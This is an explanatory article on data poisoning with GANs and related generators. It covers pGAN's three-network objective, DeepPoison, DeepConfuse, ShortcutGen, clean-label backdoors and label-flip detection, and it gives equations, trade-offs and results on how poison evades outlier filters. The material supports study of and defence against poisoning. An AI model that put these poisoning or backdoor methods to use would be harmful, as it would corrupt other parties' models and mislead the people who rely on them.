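# GAN-generated data poisoning: how it works, why it is hard to detect, and how much it takes

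## What is data poisoning, and where does a GAN come in?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning happens before the model enters service, whereas in evasion the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input to it during use. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one can produce artificial examples that resemble a given set of real ones. Since 2017, researchers have experimented with using GANs and similar generators to create poisoned data, reasoning that fakes resembling genuine data should be harder to filter out than genuine examples with obviously wrong labels.

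Crude poisoning already happens outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users, picked up offensive statements from them. It also describes a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware, lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts, so a malicious user could gradually feed it wrong answers.

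### Why whoever supplies the data has a say

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an input, say an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Training means finding the parameters that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible over a set of labelled examples. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: 90% on the correct label costs about 0.11, and 10% costs about 2.3. With f for the model, w for its parameters, x for an input, y for its label and ℓ for the loss on one example, the trained parameters ŵ are

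ŵ = arg min over w of Σ ℓ(f(x; w), y),

where the sum runs over all the training examples.

That sum does not distinguish honest examples from malicious ones. Each example contributes a term, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total, so anyone who supplies an example has some influence on the finished model. An example that the model already fits has almost no effect, but one that contradicts the rest can have a large effect and shift the decision boundary (the line the model draws between two classes).

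### What the attacker may want

The oldest goal is to make the model worse overall, which is called an indiscriminate attack. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can, to tell one digit from another, such as 7 from 1. They used 100 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. One image has unusual influence in such a small training set, and the results varied a good deal across repeated runs.

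An error-specific attack aims to cause one kind of mistake. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make a classifier of the digits 0 to 9 classify 8s as 3s by adding as many as 40 poisoned images to 1,000 genuine ones. The error rate on 8s rose from roughly 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labeled as 3s. The attack had little effect on the other digits.

An attacker can also target a single input. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a large pre-trained image network and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. For each of the 1,099 test images, they made one poisoned picture and retrained the layer with it. The network misclassified the target image every time, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. When the target was a fish,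 the poisoned picture looked like a dog to a person and was labeled "dog", but its representation inside the network was nearly the same as the fish's. Retraining moved the boundary to put the poisoned picture on the dog side, so the network classified the fish as a dog too.

That perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit almost anything. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a different, smaller network, a single poisoned image no longer moved the boundary, because the early layers adjusted and grouped the image with its own class again. They then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded at best 60% of the time.

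A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a particular sticker on it. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker dropped by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. In their scenario, the attacker is the company the victim pays to train the model, and it has full control over the training. Later groups planted backdoors through the training data alone.

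The word "targeted" can be confusing in this literature because some authors use it for attacks on a chosen victim image and others for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer. An attack can fit one meaning without the other. For example, an attacker may want one particular image misread as anything else, or every 8 misread as a 3.

### What the attacker can do

Adding data is usually easier than altering it. Biggio and colleagues observe that an outsider can seldom access an existing training database but can often contribute new data to it, for instance through the web repositories and decoy machines that collect malware samples.

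Control over labels matters as much. In label flipping, the attacker gives genuine examples a wrong label and leaves their content unchanged, so in a two-class task 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. This takes no skill, but it requires that nobody checks the labels or that the attacker assigns them. Clean-label poison, like the dog pictures above, has a label that a human checker would accept as correct. Shafahi and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves such images on the web and waits for a data-collecting bot to pick them up. A GAN-made image may or may not be clean-label poison, since even one that looks entirely natural can have a label that a careful checker would reject.

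Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Many experiments assume the attacker knows the training data, the type of model, and its parameters. Hardly any real attacker knows that much, but researchers make the assumption to find the worst case. An attacker who knows less can build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the model under attack, and make poison that works against it in the hope that it also works against the real target. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam and ransomware detection. Poison made against one linear classifier did about as much damage to another linear classifier. It did less damage to a small neural network, and poison made against the neural network was much weaker against the linear models.

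### Counting the poison

Two measures of quantity are in use, and they are easy to confuse. The poison share, λ, is the number of poisoned examples divided by all training examples, clean and poisoned. The poison ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the clean ones only. Hence

λ = ε / (1 + ε).

If an attacker adds 1,500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones, the ratio ε is 1,500 / 50,000, or 3%, and the share λ is 1,500 / 51,500, or about 2.9%. If the attacker instead replaces 1,500 of the original images, the share is exactly 3% and the ratio is about 3.1%. The difference hardly matters at this scale, but it grows with the number of poisoned images, and a ratio of 100% is a share of only 50%.

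By this count, the single image in the support vector machine experiment was about 1% of the training data, the single dog picture was less than 0.06%, and the 40 images added to 1,000 digits were 3.8%. The experiments had such different goals that comparing these percentages is of little help in judging which attack is stronger.

### Poisoning as a problem within a problem

How should an attacker choose the poison? Write T for the clean training data, P for the poison, and H for a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the damage. L is the total loss on a set of examples. For an indiscriminate attack the problem is to

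choose P to maximise L(H; ŵ), where ŵ = arg min over w of L(T ∪ P; w).

This is a bilevel problem. At the inner level, the victim trains as usual, minimizing the loss on the clean data plus the poison P. At the outer level, the attacker chooses P to maximize the trained model's loss on clean data. The attacker can influence the model's parameters only through P.

The attacker pursues the other goals in the same way, by choosing poison for its effect on the model's loss. To make the model read 8s as 3s, the attacker takes a set of 8s, labels them all 3, and chooses the poison that makes the loss on those false labels small. For a single target or a backdoor, the attacker minimises two losses together, one on the chosen images with their false labels and one on ordinary clean images, so that the model otherwise keeps working.

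Solving this problem takes a lot of computation. The attacker usually starts with an example, often a genuine one with its label flipped, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the damage most. Finding that direction requires knowing how a slight change to the poison would change the trained parameters. *Wild Patterns* (2017) notes that the attacker therefore has to retrain the classifier again and again on the modified examples. For simple models there is a mathematical shortcut, but it involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. Computing time then grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many takes about a thousand times as long.

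Back-gradient optimisation, introduced by Muñoz-González and colleagues in 2017, avoids the matrix. It trains the model for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through them to trace the effect of the poison. This made such attacks on neural networks feasible for the first time, but the method still optimised one poisoned example at a time. An attacker who wants 1,500 of them has to repeat the procedure for each, possibly over several passes. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the classical approach intractable for deep networks. When Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues tested their own GAN-based method in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), they left the older attacks out of the comparison, citing the computation these would need for networks and datasets of that size.

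A second difficulty is that the outer problem maximises only damage, so unless the attacker adds a constraint, the search can move far from genuine data. Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the poisoned point could go, because the damage to their linear classifier keeps growing as the point moves away. In a test with two artificial clouds of points, the poisoned point ended up in a corner of the permitted square, about six standard deviations from the centre of the nearer cloud. A defender who discards unusual examples before training would have a good chance of catching it. The attacker can add a constraint against such outliers, but that makes an already slow computation slower.

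### The GAN game

GANs come from a different line of work. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a way to produce realistic data and had no interest in attacks. One network, the generator G, turns random noise z into an artificial example G(z). The other, the discriminator D, takes an example and returns the probability that it is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. In symbols the game is

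min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E is an average, taken over real examples x in the first term and over random noise z in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator D gives real examples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated examples a low probability. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the total and adjusting the generator G to lower it. G affects only the second term, so it can lower the total only by producing examples that D rates as more likely to be real.

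For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p(x) is how common an example is among real data and g(x) is how common it is among generated data. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum when the two distributions are identical. The discriminator then returns 1/2 for every example and does no better than guessing. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real GANs fall short of this optimum and can collapse, with the generator producing near-copies of a few examples.

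A GAN gives a poisoner two advantages. Once the generator is trained, it can produce each new example in one quick pass through the network, whereas the older method needed a new optimisation each time. The discriminator also supplies the constraint that the two-level problem lacked, since it penalises examples that differ from genuine data. But a perfect ordinary GAN, with correct labels, would only give the victim more good data, so the attacker has to add a reward for harm. The 2019 method pGAN, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, does this by adding a classifier to the GAN's training.

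The 2014 proof does not guarantee that a generator also rewarded for damage will produce realistic data, because its best strategy is no longer to copy the real distribution. For this reason, Muñoz-González and colleagues expect the discriminator in their own system to stay above 50% accuracy. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, write that GANs can produce poison "indistinguishable from legitimate data", but few experiments have tested how closely the poison resembles real data when the generator is also rewarded for damage. They list five generative attacks on deep networks from 2017 to 2024. Four of the five concern image classification, and two of the five use an autoencoder, a related kind of generator, instead of a GAN.

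An attacker can use a GAN to poison the data that someone else trains a classifier on, or the GAN itself can be compromised. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) studied the second case in *The Devil is in the GAN*. They trained a generator that turns ordinary noise into handwritten digits but produces a picture of a devil's face when given a secret trigger input. The victim in this case is a company that downloads a ready-made generator because training one is expensive. Companies also use generators to enlarge their training sets, so a backdoored generator could add the attacker's chosen images to the training data for their next model.

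## How does a GAN learn to make harmful training examples?

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, described an early poison generator that was rewarded for causing harm but not for realism. They assumed that the attacker knows the target network's structure and weights, and that the victim keeps retraining the network on new data.

The starting point was a slow method called direct gradient. The attacker takes a genuine image with a wrong label, changes one pixel slightly, and measures how the change affects the network's loss on a group of clean images. Repeating this for every pixel gives the direction in which to alter the whole image. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Each round of adjustment therefore takes hundreds or thousands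 of measurements.

Yang and colleagues replaced the pixel-by-pixel search with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from it. In each round, the autoencoder turns the current poisoned image into a new one, the target network updates on it, and the attacker measures the target's loss on clean images. The attacker then uses the target's gradients, which show how its loss would respond to small changes, to train the autoencoder, weighting them by whether the latest poison did more damage than the one before. Each round needs only one update of the target network, however many pixels the image has.

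The time saved depended on the size of the images and on how many clean ones the attacker used to measure damage. With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the autoencoder made one poisoned image in about 14 seconds, while the direct method took 3,448 seconds, or 239 times as long. With 10 clean MNIST images, the two methods took almost the same time, 3.8 and 4.2 seconds. On CIFAR-10 they did about equal damage, cutting accuracy from 71% to roughly 21%. On MNIST the autoencoder did less damage, cutting accuracy from 97% to 17%, while the direct method cut it to 9%.

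Those drops probably overstate the danger. Yang and colleagues formulate the attack so that the network updates on the poisoned image alone, with no clean examples to offset it, and they expect regular retraining on a larger scale to reduce the effect.

The method also had no control over how detectable the poisoned examples were, as Muñoz-González and colleagues point out. Yang and colleagues call the target network a "discriminator", after the GAN, but it never compares real images with fake ones, and the reward does not favour realistic images. They could detect their own poisoned examples simply by checking the loss that each new example causes. On MNIST, every poisoned example caused a clearly higher loss than any normal one.

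### The three networks of pGAN

pGAN, the 2019 method, brings back a real discriminator and keeps the classifier as a third network. The generator G receives random noise z and produces an example with a label that the attacker has chosen, say an image labelled "5". The discriminator D learns to tell these images from genuine 5s. The classifier C represents the victim's model. It learns from a mixture of genuine examples of every class and generated ones, in which the generated ones make up the poison share λ.

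Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data and the victim's type of model, and can choose the labels of the poisoned examples. An attacker who does not know the model can use a surrogate model as C. The attacker can also influence which errors the victim makes by choosing the classes that C handles. For example, to make a ten-digit classifier confuse 3s with 5s, the attacker trains pGAN with a classifier that handles only those two digits.

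The discriminator's objective, V, is the GAN game restricted to the poisoned class:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Here x is a genuine example with the same label as the poison. The classifier's objective, W, is its ordinary training loss with a minus sign in front:

W = −( λ · E[ℓ(G(z))] + (1 − λ) · E[ℓ(x)] ).

In this formula ℓ is the classifier's loss on one example, and x is a genuine example of any class. Because of the minus sign, C trains in the usual way when it maximises W. The combined game is

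min over G, max over D and C of αV + (1 − α)W,

where α, the detectability weight, lies between 0 and 1.

The discriminator D appears only in V and the classifier C only in W, so each trains as though the other were absent. The generator G appears in both. To lower V, G has to produce examples that D rates as genuine. To lower W, it has to produce examples on which C's loss is high, meaning that C gives their assigned label a low probability even while learning to fit them. Such examples contradict the patterns in the genuine data.

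This reward for harm is a proxy for the attacker's goal. In the two-level problem, the attacker maximises the model's loss on a separate set of clean data, but pGAN's generator maximises the loss on the poison itself. The two losses are connected because an example that the classifier fits badly strongly influences its parameters. However, a sufficiently flexible model can memorise outliers and still do well on clean data, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The advantage of the proxy is that the attacker avoids the repeated retraining of the older attacks, because the three networks train together, in turns.

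### What the detectability weight does

At α = 1, the term W drops out of the generator's objective, and pGAN becomes an ordinary conditional GAN, which produces examples of a requested class. Its 5s look like 5s and are labeled "5", so they do no harm. (*PoiCGAN* (2026), an attack on models that many parties train together, also uses a conditional GAN, but does harm by pairing images of one class with the label of another.) At α = 0, the term V drops out, and the only limit on the poison is the range of values the generator can output. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this setting as a suboptimal approximation of the older attacks, which also had no stealth constraint.

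An example with invented numbers shows what happens in between. In practice the generator does not minimise log(1 − D(G(z))). It maximises log D(G(z)), a substitution that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended because it gives a stronger training signal early on, when the fakes are still poor. For a single generated image the quantity to minimise is then

−α log D − (1 − α) λ ℓ.

This example uses three candidate images, all labelled "5", with λ set to 0.5. The last three columns give the score at different values of α, and the lowest score in each column is best for the generator.

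| Candidate image | D: chance it is genuine | C: chance it is a 5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 5 | 50% | 90% | **0.69** | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| A 5 with traits of a 3 | 40% | 20% | 0.92 | **0.06** | −0.80 |
| A plain 3 | 2% | 2% | 3.91 | 0.98 | **−1.96** |

The ordinary 5 scores best when stealth gets full weight, and the plain 3 scores best when it gets none. The plain 3 is what an attacker would get from label flipping. At intermediate weights, the hybrid scores best because it loses few points from the discriminator and gains many from the classifier.

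α is easy to misread. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as indicating the probability that the poison evades detection. It is only a weight in the generator's objective, so a setting of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the poison will get past a filter. How much gets past depends on the filter, and pGAN trains against its own discriminator and no other detector.

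### Two overlapping clouds

Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with points on a plane. They drew 500 points from each of two slightly overlapping clouds, one green and one blue. They attacked a logistic regression classifier, which here separates the clouds with a straight line. All the poison was labeled green, so the discriminator compared it with genuine green points.

At α = 1, the poison covered the green cloud, as it would with a standard GAN. Lowering α moved it towards the region where the clouds overlap. Green labels are plausible there because the region contains some genuine green points, but they harm the classifier because it contains blue points too. At α = 0.2, the poison was still close enough to the genuine green points that most of it would not count as an outlier.

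At α = 0, the generator placed the poison far past the overlap, well outside the genuine green data. With a straight boundary, the loss on a wrongly labelled point keeps growing as the point moves deeper into the wrong side, so without the discriminator nothing keeps the poison near real data. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same problem with their linear classifier in 2012. Muñoz-González and colleagues add that a non-linear classifier would have produced very different results.

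They then tested the damage on a new classifier, trained without a filter on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones, a poison ratio of 20% or about 17% of the training set. The poison made at α = 0 was very effective, but it lay where a simple distance check could find it. At every other setting they tried, the effect was "very reduced", so the poison that could pass for genuine data did little damage. They put the weak effect down to the simplicity of the problem, because the boundary is hard to move with two features and little overlap between the classes. They meant the example only as an illustration, and on handwritten digits the stealthier settings did raise the error rate.

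### Why the discriminator never ends up guessing

pGAN's discriminator stays above 50% accuracy as long as α is below 1 and the reward for harm has any effect, because poison with exactly the same distribution as genuine data of its class would be harmless. To do damage, the generator has to produce some kinds of example more often than they occur naturally, such as 5s that resemble 3s.

The best discriminator's accuracy measures that difference. When half the examples are real and half are generated, its accuracy is 1/2 plus half the total variation distance, which is the fraction of one distribution that would have to move to turn it into the other. If a poison distribution differs from the genuine one by 30%, the best discriminator could therefore tell them apart with 65% accuracy. Each image may still look normal, because the difference can lie in how often such images occur.

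pGAN's discriminator trains on examples already marked as real or generated, so it is no use as a detector to a defender, who would not need one if they already knew which examples were generated. The attacker cannot use 50% discriminator accuracy as the signal to stop training. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead look for a point at which none of the three networks can improve its own objective with a small change. They warn that pGAN, like other GANs, can be difficult to train and prone to collapse.

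### Why a small poison share makes the generator timid

The share λ in the formula for W need not match the share of poison that the attacker later puts into the victim's data. In the two-cloud experiment, λ was 0.8 during pGAN's training, while poison made up about 17% of the test classifier's data.

The gap arises because λ multiplies the reward for harm. When λ is small, the generator receives a weaker signal from the classifier than from the discriminator, so it learns mostly to make examples that look genuine. The table shows the same effect. With α at 0.5, the hybrid 5 scored best when λ was 0.5. If λ falls to 0.05 and α stays the same, the hybrid's score rises to 0.42 and the ordinary 5 becomes the best choice at 0.34, making the attack almost harmless.

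When Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a classifier of 3s and 5s, generators trained with a small λ did less damage, even though the victim always received the same amount of poison. They therefore prefer a large λ in training even when the attacker expects to inject little poison. But C then becomes a less faithful model of the victim, because it learns from far more poison than the victim's model will.

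### DeepPoison: copying features from another class

pGAN makes new images from noise, but an attacker can also train a generator to alter existing ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPoison*, did this to plant a hidden association. Their generator adds faint features of one class to images of another, for example traces of a 9 to pictures of 4s. After training on such images, the victim's model makes the intended mistake on ordinary, unaltered pictures, so the attacker does not have to add a trigger later.

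Chen and colleagues' abstract describes two discriminators, one that limits the size of the alteration and one that stands in for the target model. In the method section, the second is a feature extractor, a part of the target network that turns an image into a list of internal features. The loss is the sum of three terms: the usual GAN term, the pixel difference between the altered image and the original, and the difference between the altered image's features and those the attacker wants to copy. The generator is trained to match these fixed features, not to raise a classifier's loss as pGAN's generator is. The feature extractor does not change during this training.

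On two collections of face photographs, DeepPoison reached a success rate as high as 91.74% at a poison ratio of 7%. Chen and colleagues also report that it succeeded more often than seven other attacks at the same poison ratio, on faces, digits and CIFAR-10 images. Their significance test adds little support for this claim. They tested the hypothesis that DeepPoison was the weaker attack, and treated any p-value above 0.05 as proof that this was false. In fact, a p-value above 0.05 means that the data do not rule the hypothesis out. Read correctly, the test favours DeepPoison in only one of its eight comparisons.

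### Hiding the poison with a limit on pixels

Another way to keep poison inconspicuous is to do without the discriminator and simply limit how far any pixel may change. DeepConfuse, introduced by Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) in *Learning to Confuse*, uses a network similar to an autoencoder to add a small amount of noise to every training image, and leaves all the labels correct. With g for the noise generator, the problem is to

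choose g to maximise Σ ℓ(f(x; ŵ), y), where ŵ = arg min over w of Σ ℓ(f(x + g(x); w), y).

The victim trains on the noisy images, and the attacker maximises the resulting model's loss on clean ones. This full two-level problem was harder to solve than pGAN's simplified version, which measures loss on the poison instead. When Feng and colleagues alternated between updating the classifier and the generator, neither network converged. They had to train the classifier first, record its steps, and then go back over the record to update the generator.

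Accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.3% to 0.25% on MNIST and from 77% to 29% on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs with two classes, a songbird and a jellyfish, it fell from 88.5% to 54%, about what guessing would give. The MNIST result is far below the 10% that guessing would give, so that classifier was systematically wrong. Feng and colleagues found a likely explanation when they gave the trained classifiers the noise alone. The MNIST classifier still predicted the correct class 95% of the time, and the CIFAR-10 one 73%. They had learned to classify images by the noise, which clean images do not contain.

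These figures come from tests in which every training example was poisoned, so they are not comparable with pGAN's. Feng and colleagues distinguish their task from ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only a few examples. They imagine an organisation that releases its data for review but does not want anyone to build a working model from it.

ShortcutGen reaches a similar result much faster. In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) trained its generator against a classifier with fixed random weights. They call this classifier a discriminator, although it sorts images into classes rather than judging whether they are real. Unlike pGAN's generator, which maximises the loss, this one minimises it, making each image easier to classify. Because a random network has learned nothing about cats or ships, the generator can do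 this only by adding an artificial pattern that goes with each class. The victim's model then learns this pattern as a shortcut instead of learning the content of the picture. When the researchers used a well-trained classifier instead of the random one, the attack lowered accuracy by only 2%.

ShortcutGen took two hours to train and DeepConfuse took ten days on the same graphics card. After 60 passes through the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, a victim's model was 10% accurate with the basic version of ShortcutGen and 13% accurate with DeepConfuse, compared with 94% without poisoning. A victim who stopped training early would have had a more accurate model, particularly against ShortcutGen. Accuracy peaked at 61% after four passes with the basic version of ShortcutGen, but never rose above 33% with DeepConfuse. When van Vlijmen and colleagues trained ShortcutGen's generator on randomly varied versions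 of the images, the peak fell to 39%, but the final accuracy rose to 36%.

Researchers continue to build attacks of this kind. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) targets systems that produce images. It adds a separate poisoning network to a generator and a discriminator, and again limits the pixel changes. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) plants a backdoor in a classifier by altering each poisoned image differently and giving them all the attacker's chosen label.

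### Backdoors with correct labels

A GAN can also help with a problem specific to backdoor attacks. Usually, the attacker stamps a trigger on a few images of any class and gives them all the same target label, so most of the labels are visibly wrong. The attacker could keep the labels correct by using only images from the target class, but Turner and colleagues found that the attack then hardly works. On CIFAR-10, even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, it succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A model can recognise a bird by its shape, so it is unlikely to learn that a small pattern in the corner also means "bird".

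Their solution was to make the poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the model would have to rely on the trigger. In one version they used a GAN. A trained generator turns each noise vector into an image, and neighbouring vectors give similar images. For a picture x₁ from the target class and a picture x₂ from another class, they searched for the vectors z₁ and z₂ whose images come closest to the two pictures. They then generated an image from a point partway between the vectors,

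x = G((1 − τ) z₁ + τ z₂),

added the trigger and kept the label of x₁. With τ at 0.2 the result is mostly a frog, say, with a little horse mixed in, and every such image they inspected still matched its label. The GAN in this attack is an ordinary one, with no reward for harm. The harm comes from what the attackers do with its output.

In the other version, Turner and colleagues used adversarial perturbations instead of a GAN. They altered the original picture, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increased the loss of a separately trained classifier. Attackers use the same technique in evasion. It worked better than the GAN, especially when larger changes were allowed. With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time on half of the classes.

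Turner and colleagues suggest that the GAN's images were too blurry. If an image has no clear features, the model needs only a weak link between trigger and label to classify it correctly. During the attack, however, the trigger has to outweigh the features of a sharp, natural photograph of something else. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class to the training images, so the model learns to rely on the trigger even when other features strongly indicate a different class. Consistent with this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger, while adding a lot made it weaker.

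The correct labels protect this poison from human checkers more than from automatic filters. In an earlier version of the work, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, the same three researchers accept that a filter might flag their images as outliers, and aim only to get them past a human check. They also call the success of the GAN version "mediocre". *HaS-Nets* (2020), which proposes a defence against backdoors, later tested the GAN version with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. With a milder setting, the attack failed to plant a backdoor in the defended network on either dataset. *HaS-Nets* concludes that GAN-made backdoors with correct labels are weaker than conventional ones.

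## Is GAN-made poison harder to detect than flipped labels?

GAN-made poison is probably harder to detect than random label flips, because current methods find nearly all of those flips. The two are much closer in difficulty when the attacker chooses the flips carefully. The pGAN experiments do not settle the question, because flipped labels also tend to pass the filter they used.

### Why a random flip stands out

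Suppose someone changes only the label on a clear picture of a truck, from "truck" to "deer". The pictures most similar to it are other trucks, nearly all labeled "truck". The false label also causes a high loss, because a model that has learned from the rest of the data gives "deer" a very low probability.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a defence that compares each training example with the k examples most similar to it. If a large enough share of those k examples have the same label, the defence assigns that label to the training example, whatever its original label was.

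They tested the defence against an attack that tries every possible flip, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most harmful flip, and repeats. They used three two-class tasks with 100 training examples each: diagnosing breast cancer, telling 1s from 7s, and recognising spam. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the cancer and spam data and slightly above it on the digits.

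The defence had an advantage in this test because the flips that harm a linear classifier most lie far from the decision boundary, where neighbouring examples share a label. Paudice and colleagues also gave the defender 100 trusted examples for choosing k, as many as the training set contained. Where the classes overlap, the method also relabels genuine examples, and it slightly increased the error when there was no attack.

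Later work on larger datasets used the loss to find wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took an image network already trained on other pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels replaced at random. Ranking the examples by loss after two passes through the data gave an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

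Timing matters because a network that trains for long enough memorises its wrong labels, and their loss falls. After 40 passes, the AUC of the loss had fallen to 0.929. Li and colleagues recovered most of that drop by looking at gradients, which show how each example would change the network's parameters. They ignored the gradient's size, which shrinks as the network fits the label, and kept only its pattern. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class, but relabelling it "cat" produces a pattern that matches that of other cats. This check had an AUC of 0.995 even after the network had memorised the labels.

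Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, got somewhat weaker results with a small network trained from scratch. Each method flagged exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the best method missed about 7% of the flipped labels.

### Flips that are harder to find

Human mistakes are a better guide to a careful attacker than random flips, because people tend to confuse things that look alike. Pickler and colleagues also tested labels that human annotators had given to the CIFAR-10 pictures, and these errors were harder to find. In a set where 40% of the labels were wrong, the best method missed 13% of the errors, compared with 6% for random flips at a rate of 50%. In a set where 9% were wrong, the best method missed 23%, partly because errors are harder to pick out when there are fewer of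 them.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap using photographs of 1,000 species, with 40% of the photographs mislabelled. Their method detected 97% of the wrong labels when the false species was random, but only 49% when it came from the same broad group as the true one.

An attacker can choose flips even more deliberately. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels but no pictures. It changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels (3%). In the truck-to-deer version, the poisoned model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

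A neighbour check's success at finding these flips depended on how it measured similarity. In the version that relabels dogs as cats, a check based on the poisoned model's own features had an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. The model had learned to fit the false labels, so it placed the mislabelled dogs close to the cats. The same check had an AUC of 0.967 when it used features from DINOv2, a public image network trained on unlabelled pictures. Dey and Islam caution that DINOv2 was trained on pictures much like those in CIFAR-10, and that the method may work less well on medical scans or satellite images.

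The poisoned model's loss was also poor at identifying flipped labels. Its AUC was 0.757 for dogs and cats, and a defender would have had to delete 29,393 clean pictures to catch 90% of the flips.

Dey and Islam also counted how many pictures of one class could take another class's label without looking out of place. A picture passed their test if at least half of its neighbours already had the new label. The test allowed 265 dogs to be labelled as cats, but no picture passed for 29 of the 90 possible pairs of classes, including trucks labelled as deer.

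The researchers then deleted the most suspicious examples and retrained the model. For trucks and deer, the attack's success rate fell to 0.2%. For three pairs of similar classes, it stayed at about 24%. The test included only one pair without inconspicuous flips, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. On pictures of dogs and cats, Confident Learning, an established method, had a slightly higher AUC than the check Dey and Islam preferred (0.959 against 0.951). But when they used each method to delete the same number of pictures, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the other check. This can happen because AUC reflects the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the top-ranked examples.

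An attacker can also tailor flipped labels to a known defence without using a generator. When the attacker chose flips to evade a check that compares each picture with the average of its class, that check found only 1.4% of them, but a neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips.

### pGAN's image tests

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN mainly on two pairs of similar classes. One was 3s and 5s from MNIST, with the poison labelled "5". The other was sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, with the poison labelled "ankle boot".

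They gave the defender 500 trusted images per class to train an outlier filter, which scores a new image by its distance from trusted images with the same label. They set the filter to keep about 95% of genuine data. They then trained the victim's classifier on a separate set of 500 images per class, after the filter had removed the outliers. For each value of the detectability weight α, they trained five generators and tested each one ten times.

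Poisoned images replaced genuine images of the same class, so the two classes stayed the same size. At a poison share of 40%, 400 of the 1,000 images were poisoned, making up 80% of those labelled "5". With that share and α at 0.1, the error on MNIST rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. Higher values of α did less damage. The error on Fashion-MNIST started higher, at 4.75%, but rose by less.

For every α of 0.1 or more, the filter rejected a smaller fraction of the poison than of the genuine data. Muñoz-González and colleagues attribute this to the generator rarely producing unusual examples. Genuine handwriting includes some very odd 5s, which lie far from the trusted ones, whereas pGAN's 5s stay closer to the typical range.

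The discriminator may only partly explain why the poison evaded the filter. At α = 0, where the generator is not trained to make realistic images, the filter still did not reject a very large fraction of the poison. The researchers suggest that 3s and 5s are so similar that even a 3 labelled "5" lies fairly close to genuine 5s. If so, the filter would have had trouble with flipped labels as well.

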